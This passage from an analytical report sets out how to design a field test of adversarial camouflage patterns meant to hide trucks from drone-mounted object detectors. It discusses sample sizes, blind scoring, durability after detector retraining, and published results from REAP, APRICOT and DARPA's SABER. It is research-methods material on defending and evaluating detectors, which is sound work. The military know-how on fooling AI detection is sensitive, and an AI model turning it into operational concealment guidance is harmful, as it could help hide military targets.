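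Light deserves this much care because it can change a patch's measured effect. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that uses software to add patches to photographs of real road signs. It compared patches adjusted to the light in each photograph with patches left at their original brightness. The unadjusted patches lowered AP by 15 points more than the adjusted ones on Faster R-CNN, and by 17 points more on YOLOF, another detector. Correcting the perspective made less difference.

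The drone should record its position with every frame. In *APRICOT*, the photographers didn't measure the viewing angle, so three people later judged whether each picture showed the patch head-on, at an angle or at a steep angle. All three agreed on only about 70% of the pictures.

Blind scoring is difficult because anyone who sees a zebra-striped truck knows which covering it has. Position sensors on the truck and the drone can largely solve this, since software can use their readings to calculate the truck's true bounding box without anyone drawing it. A program then scores the detector's box against the true one by rules fixed before the first flight. If a case needs human judgement, the judge sees only the outlines of the two boxes on a blank background. The statistician receives the results labelled A to E and learns which covering is which after finishing the analysis.

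The rules should produce two scores, one that accepts any box in the right place and one that also requires the right class.

### Why the unit is a pass and not a frame

Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same thing. If glare on the door hides a truck from the detector in one frame, it probably does so in the next, so 20 frames from one pass contain much less information than one frame from each of 20 passes. Treating frames from the same pass as independent makes chance differences look like firm results.

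The share of frames in which a detector misses a truck also doesn't show how often the truck would get through a whole pass undetected. Suppose the detector misses it in 17% of frames and each pass lasts 20 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the truck in every frame of a pass would be 0.17 to the power of 20, which is practically zero. If all the misses fell in the same passes, the truck would go undetected in 17% of passes, which would be a useful amount of protection.

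The number of passes depends on how small a difference the test should be able to find. On the Peugeot, YOLOv5 missed about 4% of pictures without the film and 17% with it. A usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and to want an 80% chance of finding a real one of the expected size. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent observations needed for each covering is

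n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.17, n is about 86.

Frames from the same pass count for less. If each pass supplies m frames and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of frames has to grow by the factor

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 20 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the number of frames needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Each covering then needs 86 × 10.5 = 903 frames, or about 45 passes, which makes 225 passes for all five coverings. This fits the balanced order exactly, with nine rounds of five blocks.

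Longer recordings would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even an endless pass counts as only two independent observations, so the test would still need 43 passes. The 0.5 is an assumption that a short pilot should check, because the number of passes depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.2 would lower the number to about 21, and 0.9 would raise it to 78. If the only result recorded for a pass is whether the detector ever reported the truck, each pass is one observation, and telling 4% from 17% takes 86 passes.

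Forty-five passes are enough for the comparison between a bare vehicle and a wrapped one, but the more interesting differences are smaller.

| Question | Miss rates to tell apart | Independent observations per covering | Passes per covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the covering do anything? | 4% and 17% | 86 | 45 |
| Is a 5-point effect left after retraining? | 4% and 9% | 380 | 200 |
| Does the computed pattern beat a control that does about half as well? | 11% and 17% | 523 | 275 |

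The third question needs six times as many passes as the first. A test planned around the Peugeot figures would therefore probably fail to show whether optimisation contributed anything, even if it contributed 6 of the 13 points. Comparing coverings within each block, where light and route are the same, should somewhat reduce the number of passes needed. Hingun and colleagues observe that physical tests of patches are usually too small to support statistical conclusions.

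Testing five coverings against five detectors gives 25 miss rates and many possible comparisons. At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons with no real difference will look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison before they start. For durable concealment, it is the computed pattern against the control on the detector retrained with exposure. To make the comparison fair, that detector must have trained on equal numbers of pictures of the pattern and the control.

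### A durability curve

"Retrained with exposure" can mean anything from a handful of pictures to many thousands, so a single miss rate after retraining isn't very informative. It would be better to plot the miss rate against the number of labelled pictures of the pattern used in retraining, at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. The gaps widen because a detector probably learns more from the first few pictures than from the same number added later. Stein and colleagues varied the share of edited pictures in the training mix but always used 1,080 edited pictures, so their results don't provide this curve.

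The curve needs a baseline from the same retrained detector. If M(k) is the miss rate for the pattern after training on k pictures of it, and M₀(k) is the same detector's miss rate for the plain repaint, the concealment that remains is

D(k) = M(k) − M₀(k)

These invented curves show four possible outcomes. The plain repaint has a miss rate of 4% throughout.

| Outcome | 0 pictures | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | D(1,000) |
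|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 17% | 16% | 15% | 15% | +11 points |
| Slow to learn | 17% | 16% | 12% | 6% | +2 points |
| Quick to learn | 17% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 0 |
| Giveaway | 17% | 8% | 3% | 1% | −3 points |

Only the first row counts as durable, because its curve levels off well above the baseline. The researchers should fix the margin in advance. One reasonable rule would require D(1,000) to be at least 5 points after allowing for sampling error, and the curve to fall by no more than a point or two between 100 and 1,000 pictures. If the curve is high but still falling steeply at 1,000, they need a measurement at 10,000 to tell whether the concealment lasts. A pattern that detectors learn slowly could still be useful to an army that repaints often.

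Comparing D(1,000) for the computed pattern and the control would then show how much of any lasting effect came from optimisation. Measuring the curve for the control, the dazzle and the computed pattern takes ten versions of the detector, with one shared starting point and three more for each covering. Training each version three times makes 30 training runs.

A test may find no effect even though the pattern still has one. If a detector reports the truck in all 45 passes, the true chance of missing it on a pass could still be as high as about 6%. Anyone claiming that retraining has defeated a pattern should also check that the upper limit for D is below a set margin.

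The *REAP* results suggest that the curve's shape may differ a lot between detectors. Hingun and colleagues put their patches through a harder test than the one for the curve, because they trained the detectors on constantly recomputed patches and then computed new patches against the trained detectors. The table gives miss rates for road signs carrying two patches of 10 by 20 inches (25 by 51 centimetres). Signs given the wrong class count as missed.

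| Detector | Ordinary training, no patch | Ordinary training, patches | Adversarial training, no patch | Adversarial training, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 72.8% | 21.0% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 62.8% | 9.4% | 3.6% |

After adversarial training, the patches still raised YOLOF's miss rate by 37 points. On DINO, patched signs became easier to detect than bare ones. The researchers think DINO may have overfitted to some of the patches. A single 10-by-10-inch patch either raised the trained detectors' miss rates by less than 2 points or lowered them. The test didn't include a plain patch for comparison, and two large patches hide much of a sign, so part of the remaining effect on YOLOF could come simply from covering the sign.

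### False alarms, heat, tracking and people

A retrained detector can lower its miss rate by reporting more detections overall. The test therefore needs several hours of recordings with no target vehicles, but with civilian lorries, striped barriers, shop signs and other things that resemble the camouflage patterns.

A hypothetical detector raises two false alarms an hour before retraining. After retraining, it misses only 5% of painted trucks at the same confidence threshold, but raises 12 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to return to two false alarms an hour increases the miss rate to 9%. The fair comparison uses the 9% figure, because an operator who can handle two false alarms an hour may not be able to handle 12. Hingun and colleagues instead chose the threshold for each detector that best balanced precision and recall on a separate set of pictures, which is reasonable for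 a benchmark but doesn't hold the false alarm rate constant.

A drone can record with a thermal camera and an ordinary one on the same pass. The trucks' engines should run for the same length of time before each flight, and some passes should be after dark. The results should give the miss rate for each camera alone and for the two together. If the thermal camera finds nearly every truck, the durability curve for the ordinary camera matters only where drones don't carry a thermal one.

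Tracking software links detections from frame to frame, so a detector that misses the truck in most frames may still give an alarm. The test should fix a rule for what counts as an alarm, for example three detections in five consecutive frames, and record the distance to the truck at the first alarm. For drones that follow a target chosen by a person, the test also needs a second measurement, in which someone marks the truck at the start of the recording and the test checks whether the software can track it until the end.

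Human operators can watch the same recordings, with and without the detector's boxes. No operator should see the same stretch of road twice, because they will remember where the truck was. Many of the recordings should contain no truck. Some operators would watch one screen and others four, because the combined miss rate of software and people probably depends on the number of screens per person.

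### What existing datasets and trials supply

*APRICOT* comes closest to the design in its use of random assignment. Twenty volunteers each received three printed patches, chosen at random from 60, and photographed them in at least five public places, which produced 1,011 pictures. But the patches were meant to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple or a suitcase, rather than hide anything.

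Patches pasted onto images produced a false detection 77% of the time on Faster R-CNN, compared with 38% for the photographed prints. On SSD the rate fell from 65% to 17%. These drops can't be attributed to printing alone, because the pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the image and the photographed ones usually filled about 2%. The collection also has no control patches. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so a plain square of card might have caused some of the same errors.

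In *APRICOT*, Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find patches using only digitally pasted examples, and they report that it flagged printed patches with high precision. This supports using synthetic pictures to expose detectors to patches during retraining, although high precision means few false alarms, and the detector may still have missed many patches.

*REAP* covers 14,651 real road signs in 8,433 street photographs, far more than physical tests do. Its patches are digital, but the researchers checked their rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. They also tried a cruder simulation, with artificial signs pasted onto backgrounds. There, 73% of attacks with the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN, compared with only 39% in the realistic version. Results on the artificial signs also did not predict which kinds of sign would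 be easiest to attack. A flat sign is much simpler to render than a truck, so *REAP* can't replace a field test of vehicles.

*APRICOT* came out of GARD, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran to defend AI against deception. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* also lists Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations, and a toolbox for attacking and defending models. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA has passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Armory could help researchers run the five detectors the same way every time, but they would still need the recordings.

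DARPA's newer programme, SABER, plans field exercises in which a team of attackers is to combine physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic jamming, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and then against a drone. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The drone carries an ordinary camera and optionally a thermal one, and the plan varies conditions systematically. Repeated testing on real machines is the main thing missing from the published camouflage tests.

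SABER's measurements answer a different question, however. The main ones are the ground vehicle's average speed and the share of missions that the drone completes. If a mission fails after the attackers have used both paint and jamming, the result doesn't show what the paint contributed. The programme scores the attackers by

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without, T and C are the time and cost of the attack, and the θs are weights that add up to one. R can therefore rise because the attackers worked faster or more cheaply, with no change in how well the attack worked. The published plan doesn't mention control coverings or retraining the system on the attacks. The attackers also know more than a truck crew would. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set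 of answers to bidders, the agency says that the teams supplying the vehicles will start giving the attackers details at the programme's launch.

Armies have traditionally tested camouflage by having people search landscapes, or pictures of them, for a target. The field test can use these established methods for its human observers. *Evaluation techniques for modern military camouflage*, a research review, calls for methods that test camouflage against both human observers and AI.

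Search experiments are slow, so some researchers use a detector in place of human observers. *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022) compared human observers' performance with YOLO's scores for a soldier in camouflage clothing moving through a rural scene, and the two agreed closely. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong correlation. According to the Voronoi study, the agreement was weaker at close range, where high contrast or outline-breaking shapes affected the results.

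Dazzle paint has both of those features. A computed pattern is even worse, because its designers aimed to lower a detector's score without regard to what people see. A low YOLO score for such a pattern is no evidence that it hides anything from an operator, so a detector can't replace the human observers in the field test.

The details that matter most in war are probably secret, such as which detectors drones carry, what images those detectors were trained on, what threshold they use and how often they miss camouflaged vehicles. SABER's plan marks points beyond which information is classified or otherwise restricted, so some of its results are unlikely to become public. SABER also can't finish before the middle of 2027, because proposals for the 24-month programme were due in May 2025, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

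There may be less secret evidence than outsiders suppose. DARPA's *SABER* page says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA has access to classified work and would know of many American trials. But it has a reason to stress the gap its programme is meant to fill, and it may not know what Russia, Ukraine or China has tested.

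A university could run the field test without secret information, using ordinary lorries and open detectors. If it published the recordings, an army could privately run its own detector on them and measure the detector's miss rate for each covering without disclosing anything about the software.
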